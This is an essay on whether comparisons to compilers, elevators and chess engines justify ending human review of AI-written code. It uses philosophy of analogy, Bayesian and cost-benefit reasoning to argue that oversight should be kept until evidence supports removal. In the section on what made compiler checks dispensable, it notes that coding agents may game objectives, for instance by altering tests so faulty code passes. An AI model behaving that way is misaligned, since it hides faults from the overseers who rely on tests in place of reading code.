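# Inevitability Analogies and the Case for Giving Up Human Oversight

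## The argument from past technologies to the end of human checking

An inevitability analogy is an argument that people will or should stop checking a machine's work because they stopped checking an earlier machine once it had matured. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the earlier machine is usually the automatic elevator or the compiler, a tool programmers have relied on for decades. The newer machine is usually a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) to write and change software on request. The same reasoning appears in writing about self-driving cars.

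Human oversight means the arrangements that let people inspect, correct or stop what an automated system does. A human check is one act of oversight, in which a person examines a machine's output before it takes effect. A company can drop a check and keep oversight, for example, if nobody reads the code any more but somebody can still withdraw the product. *Agentic Programming* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes oversight in this broader sense, with agents generating the code while humans oversee them and stay responsible for what the software does.

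In February 2026 Scott Francis reported the analogy in about its shortest form, as a reply to people who want to review what an AI has written: "Do you review your compiler output?" The question has force because hardly anyone does. A compiler translates programs from languages such as C, which people can read, into long lists of very simple instructions, the only thing a processor can run. Assembly language is a barely readable way of writing those instructions down. The compiler may choose where to store a number or how to arrange a loop, but as an engineer explains in Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), it has to preserve what the program means, and if it accidentally changes the meaning, it has a bug.

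Code review happens at a different point. One programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and another reads and approves it before it joins the product. In *The last reader*, Ward (2026) imagines a senior engineer with one pull request left on a Friday afternoon. The tests pass and the feature works, but the engineer can't follow the AI-written code, and from Monday no human at the company will read any of it. Ward thinks software is heading this way. Anyone who asks the compiler question invites that engineer to treat the AI's code as a translation and the request that produced it as the real program.

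### Compilers, elevators and chess engines

*Read the code* quotes a Mastodon thread in which the developer Steve Troughton-Smith compares AI coding agents to compilers. "These agents are the new compilers," he wrote, "and prompting them is the new programming." Developers don't generally audit what their compiler generates, he argued, and he expected manual review of LLM-written code to "fall by the wayside too". Reece, a developer who reads everything that AI helps him with, rejects the comparison because a compiler never makes decisions about how an app should be designed.

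Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, gives the fullest account of the history behind this argument. He remembers older programmers who at first read the compiler's assembly code to see whether they liked it, then gradually learned to trust the compiler and stopped looking. A few experts still tuned assembly by hand, for instance to get the most out of a games console, but everyone else came to treat the compiler's output as a black box. Dash draws the parallel tentatively, writing, "We may be seeing that pattern repeat itself."

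This argument is common and not new. In *I still care about the code* (2025), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks recalls hearing "it's like Assembly" ever since AI coding assistance began to catch on. At an invitation-only conference in New York, several people building with AI told the Trail of Bits engineer that developers would soon never need to look at code, and that the doubters resembled the old guard who had resisted C. Erik Schluntz, a researcher on coding agents, called compilers "my favorite analogy" in Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*, a 2025 talk about putting unread code into real products.

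Every such argument reasons from a source case, the past technology, to a target case, the present one. The favoured source case for self-driving cars is the elevator. Waymo's *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream* opens its list with elevators, which once had attendants, and notes that passengers were reluctant to ride in the first "driverless" ones. It then lists aviation safety technology, automated trains and driving aids such as cruise control, and asks whether future generations will speak of self-driving in the same way. Waymo returned to elevators in *Your Top Questions About Autonomous Vehicles and the Future, Answered* (2021), under the question of whether autonomous vehicles are the wave of the future. That piece mentions them near seatbelts and airbags, which never replaced a human check, so Waymo's point is partly the looser one that people get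 used to new technology.

Philip Su, a former engineer at Meta and OpenAI, uses chess as his analogy. Duarte interviewed him in *AI-Assisted Coding* about what Su calls lights-out codebases, where no human ever sees the source code. Su borrows the phrase from data centres that run without workers. A free chess program on a phone now beats the best players in the world, and Su says it would be "patently ridiculous" for a chess master to review each of its moves for mistakes.

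The precedent can also be very recent. In September 2026 Santiago Valdarrama claimed that programmers will stop reading code, just as they stopped writing it. Martin (2026) reasoned the same way a few weeks later in *Human PR Review Is Next*. He says programmers swore they would never let AI write their code, then let it, and "the world didn't collapse". He suspects they will let AI take over review too.

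### The argument in numbered steps

People who use the analogy rarely state all of it. Written out, it runs like this:

1. People once checked the output of technology X.
2. X matured, and the check vanished.
3. Those who objected were wrong.
4. AI is like X.
5. So human checks on AI will vanish.

Some versions of the argument give little evidence that people ever did the checking they supposedly gave up. Dash knew programmers who read assembly, but Schluntz is only "sure" that many early developers distrusted their compilers and read the output. Su doesn't claim that chess masters ever vetted an engine's moves during play, so his example includes no check that faded away. His example is a machine that outplays every human, and his argument depends on the assumption that machines will surpass every human at coding too.

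When people removed a human check, a substitute check often took over its job. This could be an interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action), a set of automated tests or an inspection regime. Waymo's account of the elevator mentions two such changes, a sensor that detects a person in the doorway and a telephone for calling help. Waymo's other examples fit the pattern less well. Pilots still fly with the aviation technologies it lists, the Washington train it describes still had a human driver working the doors, and drivers still drive cars with cruise control. Most of the examples are of machines that people came to accept while a person stayed at the controls, which is weak support for removing that person.

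The end of human checking also doesn't prove that a technology had become reliable enough to go unchecked. Intentful's *Tech History*, an essay on how humans left the loop in earlier systems, attributes the change mostly to money. It reports that when New York automated its traffic lights in the 1920s, the recorded reason was a saving of $12.5 million, because only 500 of the 6,000 officers directing traffic had to stay on that duty. The lights may also have worked well, but the analogy requires that checking had become unnecessary, and the decision to stop checking doesn't establish that.

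*Or How I Learned to Stop Worrying About AGI and Love Agents* (Rizvi-Martel, 2026) likens resistance to coding agents to the mistrust that met earlier shifts in programming, and suggests that the doubters will lose again. But it can be right to check a technology while it is young, even if the checks later become unnecessary. Dash's programmers looked at the assembly first and relaxed afterwards, and nothing in his story makes their early caution a mistake. If anything, they are a model for how to give up a check, because they had looked at the output for a while and knew what they were trusting.

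Most of the dispute is about whether AI is like the past technologies it is compared to. Reece, the Trail of Bits engineer and the Thoughtworks writer all object, in some form, that compilers are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and LLMs are not. But a deterministic tool can still make the same mistake every time, and the deeper difference is in the input. A C program is a specification, precise enough about what the system must do that people can test the output against it. A request such as "fix the authentication bug" is too vague for that, because it leaves open which bug is meant and what would count as fixing it.

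The Trail of Bits engineer asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three gave the same obvious answer. If the number is already the largest that C can hold, the C language doesn't define what happens next, whereas Python produces a bigger number. None of the models caught this difference. This is only one toy function, and the engineer concedes that no exact translation is possible without knowing what the original programmer intended for that case. The example therefore illustrates missing specifications better than careless models, since a stronger model would lack the same information.

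The analogy is closer when the earlier change is handing the writing of code to AI, since the tools and the people are the same. But Martin himself points out a different weakness, which is that programmers still had review as a safety net when they handed over the writing. That change went well with a human check in place, so it can't show what happens without one. Martin's answer is to build another safety net from tests, guardrails, monitoring and reviews by AI models other than the one that wrote the code. He still writes the requirements and tries out the finished product himself.

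### A forecast, a permission and a recommendation

Even a sound analogy would not settle what to do now. People draw three different conclusions from it: that human checks on AI will end at some point (a forecast), that people may end them now without unacceptable risk (a permission), and that people should end them now (a recommendation). The numbered argument supports only the forecast. The permission depends on how good today's systems and substitute checks are, and the recommendation also requires judging that the benefits of stopping outweigh the losses. Martin lists some of those losses. Programmers learned the codebase and kept track of their colleagues' work through review, and a team could lose that even if the number of bugs didn't rise.

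Su is only making a forecast. According to Duarte, he is clear that he isn't arguing for lights-out codebases today, only about the direction, and in the same interview he says of his own working day, "I am reviewing the code of the agents." Troughton-Smith's remark is also a forecast. The compiler question on its own is harder to classify. It makes no prediction, but when someone asks it of a colleague who is about to read a piece of code, it naturally suggests that the colleague needn't bother.

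Martin only partly fits the pattern. He writes, "It isn't safe to stop reading code," and then reports that he has stopped anyway, because reading it would mean giving up the speed he had already accepted. So he makes the forecast and, at least for his own work, acts on something like the recommendation, but he denies the permission. He can do this only because he is willing to accept the remaining bugs, and a hospital or a bank might not be.

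Schluntz predicts that engineers will leave code unread, and he also recommends it within limits. Jinks, in *From code writers to system designers and verifiers*, summarizes Schluntz's case as holding that the change is both inevitable and necessary. In the talk itself, however, Schluntz wants engineers to confine unread code to what he calls leaf nodes, parts of a system that nothing else depends on, and to keep understanding the core in depth. He argues that nobody has a good way to measure technical debt (design choices that make later changes harder) without reading the code. His team did merge a 22,000-line change written largely by Claude, Anthropic's model, without reviewing every line. But they had spent days on the requirements, and they built stress tests and gave the system inputs and outputs that a human could easily verify. Schluntz's conditions for leaving code unread are not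 based on the history of compilers.

Giving up one human check is also different from giving up human oversight altogether. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Osmani, a software engineer, withdraws his advice from two years earlier to read every line of generated code. He now holds that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Dash's plan for teams that no longer inspect code likewise includes human tests with a named, accountable party. Neither Osmani nor Dash can therefore be cited in support of ending human oversight.

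### Arguments that need no history

Removing an analogy from an argument shows how much it contributed, and much of Schluntz's argument remains without the comparison to compilers. He says that the length of task an AI can do was doubling every seven months and stood at about an hour, which left time to review the result. Once a model produces a week's work in one go, people who insist on following each step won't keep up. This argument depends on the volume of work, so it would be just as strong if compilers had never existed. Su similarly asks where the time for review will come from if developers produce five to twenty times as much code per day. These arguments show that reading all the code will take a lot of time, but not that the unread code is good. The same pressure can also support the opposite conclusion. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that review is now the most valuable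 skill in software because agents have made code easy to write.

Other arguments rest on the properties of a particular project. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security-critical parser for commands in two command-line languages, which he has used in production for months while rarely reviewing its code. He attributes this to three properties of the project, which he says most projects lack. His discussion focuses on narrow, detailed tasks, verification and quick feedback. A reader can check another project for these things, whereas the elevator analogy provides nothing similar to check.

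The Thoughtworks article *I still care about the code* proposes a more widely applicable test, which weighs how bad a failure would be, how likely it is given the task and the AI setup, and how likely somebody is to catch it. By this test, the code still matters where a failure would have a high impact and would probably go undetected, even if programmers no longer need to read assembly language. As models improve, failures should become less likely, and the same test would then require people to read less of the code.

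History can supply criteria for a test like this without predicting anything. Intentful draws several from older automation, including whether a person can react in time. The US Navy's Phalanx gun system normally runs under human control, and the operator switches it to automatic when there are too many incoming threats for a person to track. Someone deciding about AI-written code can apply the same criterion and will often get a different answer, because a pull request can usually wait until a person has read it.

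## When a historical comparison counts as evidence

Someone arguing from analogy notes that two things are alike in some ways and that the first has a further feature, then concludes that the second probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as the basic form and warns that both good and bad arguments fit it. Nobody has found a general rule for telling them apart. "Compilers went unchecked, so AI can" has this form, and so does the mistaken argument that the moon must have seas because its hollows look like the Earth's.

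An obvious way to judge a comparison is to count similarities. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 chance that they agree in any other. But the count depends on who writes the list. A compiler and a coding agent both turn text into code, save typing and had their sceptics, but a critic can list just as many differences. Some similarities also provide no evidence of others. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of lines, but this is no reason to expect congruent lines to form flocks as swans do.

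### Three accounts of a good analogy

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, judged analogies less by the number of similarities than by how the features of each thing are related. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) recounts the simplest example from her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, in which somebody wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The comparison is hopeless because shape has little to do with whether people can live somewhere, while air has a great deal to do with it. Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causally linked, in the source case, to the feature being inferred, and she ruled out any analogy whose target lacks something essential to that link. She also required the similarities to be observable, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia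 of Philosophy rejects because mathematicians reason well by analogy without observable similarities.

Any two cases differ somehow, and people who like an analogy tend to say that the differences don't matter. In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), Hesse argues that anyone who calls a difference causally irrelevant is already relying on some causal law. She also shows that it is too strict to let any known difference cancel an analogy. In Rudolf Carnap's system for calculating how far evidence supports a hypothesis, a hypothesis might start at 1/2 and rise to 3/4 (for one setting of the system) once a similar case turns up. But if the evidence includes even one known difference between the cases, the figure falls back to exactly 1/2. Hesse thought this was a serious flaw, because a chemist guessing at a property of rhodium should learn something from platinum, a very similar metal,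 and more than from oxygen. She found that a later version of Carnap's system gives this result. The differences between compilers and LLMs therefore don't automatically cancel the comparison, but anyone who dismisses them has to say what made compiler output safe to leave unread.

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), Paul Bartha requires an analogy to rest on a clear relationship that can be generalised, which he tests in two steps. The first is to state the prior association, the connection within the source case between the features the two cases share and the further feature being inferred. The second is to check the potential for generalisation. There must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the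 square has the largest area, so perhaps of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The way to judge this analogy is to list what the proof about rectangles uses and see whether any of it is missing in three dimensions, rather than to ask how much a rectangle looks like a box.

*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* describes two useful examples of analogies from nineteenth-century science, one that failed and one that succeeded. Around 1870 the physicist George Stokes suggested that the sharp lines in hydrogen's spectrum might come from something like a vibrating string. A string's frequencies are whole-number multiples of its lowest one, so hydrogen's should have been too. But when George Stoney looked for simple ratios, he found the numbers 20, 27 and 32, and many of the expected lines were missing. The idea had been worth investigating, but it failed at Bartha's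 second step.

William Froude had much more success with model ships. He worked out that a model and a ship should have the same value of v/√(gl), where v is the vessel's speed, l the length of its hull and g the strength of gravity. When they do, their resistance from waves and eddies is proportional to the cube of their length. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship, towed at a fifth of its speed, therefore meets 1/15,625 of the resistance. Froude could make a firm prediction because he knew the law that covered both vessels.

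Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks even Bartha's test is too general. He argues that no formal scheme can sort good analogies from bad, and that each inference is only as good as the particular fact that justifies it, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew and joined the advancing sunlit edge, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. He concluded that the moon has mountains. The fact of analogy here, according to Norton, is that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows in both places. The Earth was only a convenient example, and Galileo could equally have pointed to a person's nose catching the light of a lantern.

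Norton also describes how scientists test their analogies by measuring. Engineers have long used the idea that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat and momentum by the same mechanism. Measurements showed that this holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids. Nuclear physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid, and the comparison was good at predicting which nuclei would split but bad at predicting their energy levels. An analogy can be good for one conclusion and bad for another, and this could easily be true of the analogy between compilers and AI.

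Bartha and Norton disagree less than they seem to. Bartha (2020) grants that there is no universal formula for judging analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's view leaves people without useful criteria whenever the fact that licenses the analogy is unclear, as it usually is. Bartha's test is therefore a more practical starting point for someone deciding about AI, but Norton's view implies that only facts about the AI system can complete it.

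### What made the check on compilers dispensable

Bartha's first step is to ask why programmers could safely stop reading compiler output. "Compilers matured" is a weak answer because it leaves out what changed. The answer in Intentful's essay is money, which also applies very well to AI-written code but explains only why companies stop checking. To conclude that stopping is safe, one has to find what made it safe with compilers.

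A combination of things probably makes compilers trustworthy. A programming language has a definition, so anyone can demonstrate that a translation is wrong. The same compiler turns the same program into the same output, so earlier test results remain valid. Many people use the same compiler, so if one user misses a mistake, another may well notice it. Programmers also test the finished program, which tests the compiler too. Elevators have some protections that compilers lack. An interlock stops the car from moving while the doors are open, whatever the controls do, and a fault in one car can't spread to every other elevator in the city.

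These two cases suggest six properties that make a human check easier to give up, though none of the three philosophers drew up this list.

| Property | How it helps to replace a person | Compiler | Automatic elevator | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specification | People can test the output against a definite standard | Yes, the language definition | Yes, for a narrow task | Seldom a complete one |
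| Deterministic output | Past tests remain informative | Normally | Normally | Usually not |
| Rapid and visible failure | People notice mistakes before they pile up | Often | Usually | For crashes, but not for many security holes |
| A physical or logical backstop | Something else blocks the damage | Tests of the finished program | Interlocks and brakes | Only where a team has built one |
| Bounded harm | People can live with the worst mistake | No, it depends on the program | Largely, to one car | It depends what the agent can reach |
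| No errors from pursuing a goal | Mistakes don't gather where the checks are weak | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

A low error rate matters, but it is not in the table because the six properties are what let people find out the error rate and survive the errors. A technology doesn't need all six. Compilers don't have bounded harm, since they translate the software for heart monitors as well as toys, but their strength on the other properties makes up for it.

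The second step is to check whether the target has the same properties. The most important one it lacks is a specification. If an agent misreads a vague request and then writes its own tests, the tests will probably contain the same misreading, so the code will pass them.

Determinism matters less, because a tool with varying output can still be safe if something tests every output. Without determinism, though, a team can't test the tool once and then rely on it.

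The last property has no counterpart in the history of compilers, because compiler bugs have no tendency to fall where the tests are weakest. A coding agent, however, works towards an objective such as getting the tests to pass, and its training may have rewarded shortcuts, like altering a test so that faulty code passes. Errors of this kind collect in the parts that nobody checks, so a long record of passed tests is weaker evidence about the untested parts than the same record would be for a compiler. This is a critical difference in Bartha's sense, at least where the agent can see or edit the tests that are supposed to replace the human reader.

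The compiler analogy therefore fails the test as a claim about coding agents in general. This removes one reason for thinking unread AI code is safe, but it doesn't show that the code is unsafe, and other reasons may remain. The analogy is stronger for particular projects, such as Stannard's security parser and Schluntz's leaf nodes, which each have at least one of the six properties. Teams can also create several of these properties by writing a proper specification or restricting what an agent may touch. A team that has done so is in a similar position to Froude, with a known reason to expect the two cases to behave alike.

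### How far a story should move anyone

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows roughly how much a historical story should change a belief. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain human check can be safely removed. A colleague then tells them about a past technology that had a similar check removed without disaster.

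What matters is how much likelier they were to hear such a story if the check can safely go than if it can't. The past contains a great many machines, and the colleague was free to pick one after looking them over. A suitable story will therefore be available in nearly every possible world, say with probability 0.99 if the check can safely go and 0.95 if it can't. The new probability is:

(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.297 / 0.962 ≈ 0.31

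The story has moved them from 30% to 31%. Now suppose that they run a trial instead. The team lets the agent's changes through unread for a month in a sandbox, and specialists then search the result for serious defects and find none. Say that this outcome has probability 0.90 if the check can safely go and 0.15 if it can't, so that it is six times likelier in the first case:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.270 / 0.375 = 0.72

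One trial raises their estimate from 30% to 72%. It would take 44 independent stories to have the same effect, and stories about elevators and compilers are not independent, since people copy them from each other.

A defender of the analogy could fairly object that this result depends on the 0.95. If the probability of finding such a story when a check can't safely be removed were only 0.5, the same story would raise the figure from 30% to 46%, which would be real evidence. But because of selection effects and base rates, the defender could justify the lower number only by choosing the comparison before knowing how it turned out, or by counting failures along with successes. With the original numbers, finding a story barely changes the estimate, but searching hard and finding none would lower it from 30% to about 8%.

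Historical analogies also face what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Everyone already knew that elevators have no operators. In the strict Bayesian picture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, something a person already knows can't raise a probability again, because it is part of the background they started from. One solution is to let analogies influence the starting probability. The elevator may be part of why a person starts at 30% rather than 3%, but then they shouldn't count it again when someone mentions it. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* distinguishes between giving a hypothesis a non-negligible starting probability, raising that probability, and raising it above some high threshold. The compiler story can do the first, and Froude's models could do the third.

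### What one past case can settle

A single historical case can disprove a universal claim, even if the case doesn't resemble AI. If someone says that people will never accept a machine without a human in charge, elevators without operators are a counterexample. If someone says that a machine can never be trusted unchecked, compilers are a counterexample, at least when the check is reading their output. Neither counterexample requires an argument about specifications or determinism, because the claims are about all machines.

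People do make such universal claims, and it is useful to have an answer to them. But the elevator comparison doesn't answer more careful objections. A programmer who says "I don't trust this agent with our payment system yet" is not making a universal claim.

Analogies are also useful for suggesting what to investigate. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity in his laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and noise. He knew that points attract electricity and guessed that they would attract lightning too. He had no causal theory connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth, so his argument was poor by Hesse's standard, but his guess was sensible. His next sentence was "Let the experiment be made." In the 1930s the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until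 then only morphine had done. He suspected that it might also relieve pain. Researchers tested it on rats, rabbits and dogs before they tried it on people, and it did relieve pain. The compiler comparison could be useful in the same way if the people who find it convincing took it as a reason to run the trial.

### Opposite stories

For most historical comparisons that favour dropping a check, another favours keeping it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with three different things. If AI is like nuclear technology, it calls for outside audits, incident reporting and export controls. If it is a new Industrial Revolution, it calls for retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. If it is the next stage of computing after the PC, the internet and the mobile phone, costs should fall and a few companies should dominate. Makrehchi regards the three comparisons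 as complementary, and they may be, since each concerns a different side of AI. But a reader who wants stricter oversight can cite the first, and one who wants less can cite the third. Makrehchi also notes a critical difference between nuclear technology and AI: fission requires rare materials, whereas AI models spread cheaply once released. He concludes that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow.

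The larger debate about where AI is going involves a similar freedom of choice. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, will transform society. They argue that the two sides differ less over technical knowledge than over metaphors and beliefs about how history works. One of their examples is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1983 that technology would bring a radical break in human affairs. Vinge thought people could be surer of the outcome than of the process that would produce it, and called the process "not important". Bartha's test begins with the process, because without it we can't tell whether the old pattern applies to the new case.

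If two opposite stories are about equally easy to find, they roughly cancel. In the invented example, an opposing story of equal weight would bring the 31% back to 30%. Adding more stories to either side doesn't help much. It is more useful to ask what happens in each story when something goes wrong. Suppose someone answers the elevator with the airliner, which still has pilots after decades of autopilots. An elevator that detects a fault can usually stop, but an aeroplane in the air can't, which is one good reason to keep somebody on board who can deal with the unexpected. Most changes to a website are more like the elevator, because the team can restore the old version within minutes. A change that deletes customer records or sends out payments is more like the aeroplane. The same coding agent can make both kinds of change, so a team could reasonably let the easily reversed ones through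 unread and insist on reading the others.

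## From "it will happen" to "stop checking now"

Even if the forecast is right and in ten years nobody reads what an AI system has written before it takes effect, a team still has to decide what to do with the change its coding agent proposed this afternoon. Ancient philosophers regarded as a trick an argument very similar to this one: the forecast half settles the team's decision, because there is little point in defending a practice that is about to disappear.

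### The idle argument

The Roman statesman Cicero illustrates the idle argument with a sick man in *De Fato* (On Fate, in H. Rackham's 1942 translation). According to the argument, the man is fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever it is will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers called this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that it works just as well without fate, as long as we assume that the sentence "You will recover" has always been true or always been false.

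The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, granted that some facts are simple but replied that others are tied to further facts. If Socrates is to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must also have an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. Recovery from an illness can likewise depend on treatment, so that "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering". Rackham's English word for such linked events is "condestinate".

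The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply "exactly right", since the man may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, was less satisfied, but he objected to the idea of fate itself. He argued that some things are plainly in our power, and that nothing would be if earlier causes fixed everything. People can accept a forecast about AI without taking a side on whether earlier causes fix everything.

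Decision theorists find the same mistake in a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. To use invented numbers, suppose a pass is worth 100 points to him and the effort of studying subtracts 10. If he is going to pass, he gets 90 with studying and 100 without. If he is going to fail, he gets −10 with studying and 0 without. Not studying looks better by 10 points either way. But if studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 90%, he gets an average of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 points by studying and 40 by not studying. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory text, states the general rule he broke, that the possible states in a decision table (here, passing and failing) must not depend on what the person does.

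Logicians still argue about which step of the reasoning is invalid. In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin considers someone who hears a proof that precautions are useless in an air raid, senses that something is wrong with it, and heads for the shelter anyway. People can evidently reject the argument before they know which step is wrong.

The idle argument, applied to AI, is that because human checks will end, they will end whether or not anyone checks this change, so nobody needs to check it. Chrysippus's reply applies here too. If the programmers Dash remembers exposed bad compilers by reading the assembly code, and learned from it when they could safely stop, then the reading and its end were condestinate, or fated together. Checks on AI may likewise become dispensable because people insist on them until substitutes work. Historians would have to settle whether this happened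 with compilers, but the forecast that checks will end is consistent with their ending this way, so the forecast alone can't be a reason to skip them.

Checks can also be useful even if they don't change the final outcome. A patient who will be well by Friday regardless may still want pain relief on Tuesday. Similarly, if a reviewer stops a change that would have deleted customers' records, the customers keep their records even if the company later abolishes review.

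### A rule for a single check

Whether one check is worth doing depends mainly on four numbers. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious fault, r the share of such faults that the check catches, L the loss from each fault that gets through, and c the cost of the check, including any delay. A team should keep the check as long as:

p × r × L > c

The left side is the average amount a check saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, a reviewer catches 30% of these, and each fault that reaches customers costs $50,000. One review then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $75. If it takes $60 of an engineer's time, it is worth doing, but only by $15.

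If the agent improved until only 0.1% of its changes contained a serious fault, the review would save only $15. The same would be true if the team added an automated check that removed 80% of the faults the reviewer would have caught. In either case, the team should stop paying $60 for the review. But if the automated check removed only faults the reviewer would have missed, the review would still be worth the full $75, however many the check removed.

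None of the four terms involves elevators or compilers, but the team does need the agent's own record to estimate p. A forecast that p will be 0.1% in 2030 is a reason to expect to drop the review then, but it doesn't change p today. With these figures, the review breaks even when p is 0.4%, so the team can say in advance what would persuade it to stop.

Factories have used nearly the same rule for decades. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming held that, under certain conditions, a manufacturer should inspect either all of the parts it buys or none of them. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, it should inspect all of them if the fraction of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the finished product later, and none if the fraction is smaller. This is the same as the rule above when a check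 catches every fault.

Deming gives the example of a company that tested every integrated circuit it put into its televisions. A test cost $0.30 and a repair cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Only one transaction in a thousand was wrong, but that was twice the break-even rate of one in two thousand, so the store should have checked them all.

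Deming's conditions are harder to meet with AI-written code. He assumed that a test of the finished product would expose any bad part, so a bad part would at worst lead to a repair. A security hole can pass every test and reach customers, which makes L larger and much harder to estimate. He also assumed a stable process. Even "no inspection" meant sampling enough parts to know that the supplier's process was still under control, and a team that switches to a new AI model has in effect changed supplier.

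Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice agreed with Deming's rule. But in several, the process had not improved enough even after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. These are only a few cases, but they show that a factory can work towards ending a check and still have good reason to keep it.

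The formula omits some reasons to keep the check. A loss that would bankrupt the company is worse than its dollar value suggests, and review has other benefits, such as preserving the knowledge of the codebase that Martin expects programmers to lose. The formula also assumes that the team could quickly restore a check after dropping it.

### When removal is hard to undo

A team can restart its reviews after a week's pause, but disbanding the reviewers is harder to reverse because they take other jobs, and those who stay at the company may lose the skill. Economists studied how irreversibility should affect decisions about land, and Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can, in some important cases, be a reason to restrict it.

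Anthony Fisher later restated the argument in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). The owner of a piece of land can develop it now or next year. Preserving it this year leaves the owner free to build next year, but building on it now can't be undone. If the owner will know more next year about what the land is worth, preserving it this year has an extra value that a comparison of average returns leaves out.

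The same reasoning applies to a review team. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the team costs $1 million a year and catches every serious fault. Without it, there is a 70% chance that faults would cost $200,000 a year and a 30% chance that they would cost $2.5 million. If the company let the team go, it would gain $800,000 a year in the good case and lose $1.5 million in the bad one, an average gain of $110,000 a year. Over two years, the average gain would be $220,000, so the company seems to have a reason to act at once.

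Suppose another year of review would reveal which case is true. If the company waits, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second year, it lets the team go only in the good case, for an average gain of 0.7 × $800,000 = $560,000. The table compares the two choices under different assumptions.

| Situation | Average gain over two years from letting the team go now | Average gain from waiting a year and then deciding |
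|---|---|---|
| Removal is permanent, and the year reveals the true case | $220,000 | $560,000 |
| Removal is permanent, and the year reveals nothing | $220,000 | $110,000 |
| The company can bring the team back free of charge, and the year reveals the true case | $670,000 | $560,000 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the top row, where removal is permanent and the company learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from its guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the advantage of waiting, which is $340,000 here. The advantage comes from being able to choose after finding out, not from a dislike of risk, since every figure in the table is a plain average. Picking the better option once the facts are in does at least as well, on average, as picking the option that looks better beforehand. Formally, if A and B are the uncertain results of two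 choices, then E[max(A, B)] is never less than max(E[A], E[B]), where E means the average.

Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker learns by waiting. A company that keeps its reviewers but never records what they find is therefore in the middle row of the table, and pays for review without getting closer to knowing whether it could stop. Counting the serious faults that reviewers catch, and the ones that turn up later, makes the delay worthwhile.

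It is unclear how large the effect is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. But in a small survey about a lake in Iowa, the value people put on being able to wait and learn came to more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. The OECD also notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a new forest can grow where farmers cleared an old one, although it won't be the same. Likewise, a company that keeps a few practised reviewers makes its decision easier to reverse, so it can be bolder with the rest.

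### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about oversight can affect whether it comes true, because people hear it and act on it. Fisher and Severini (a different Fisher) make this point about artificial general intelligence. If it does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. Each wants to get there first, so each does more to bring it about.

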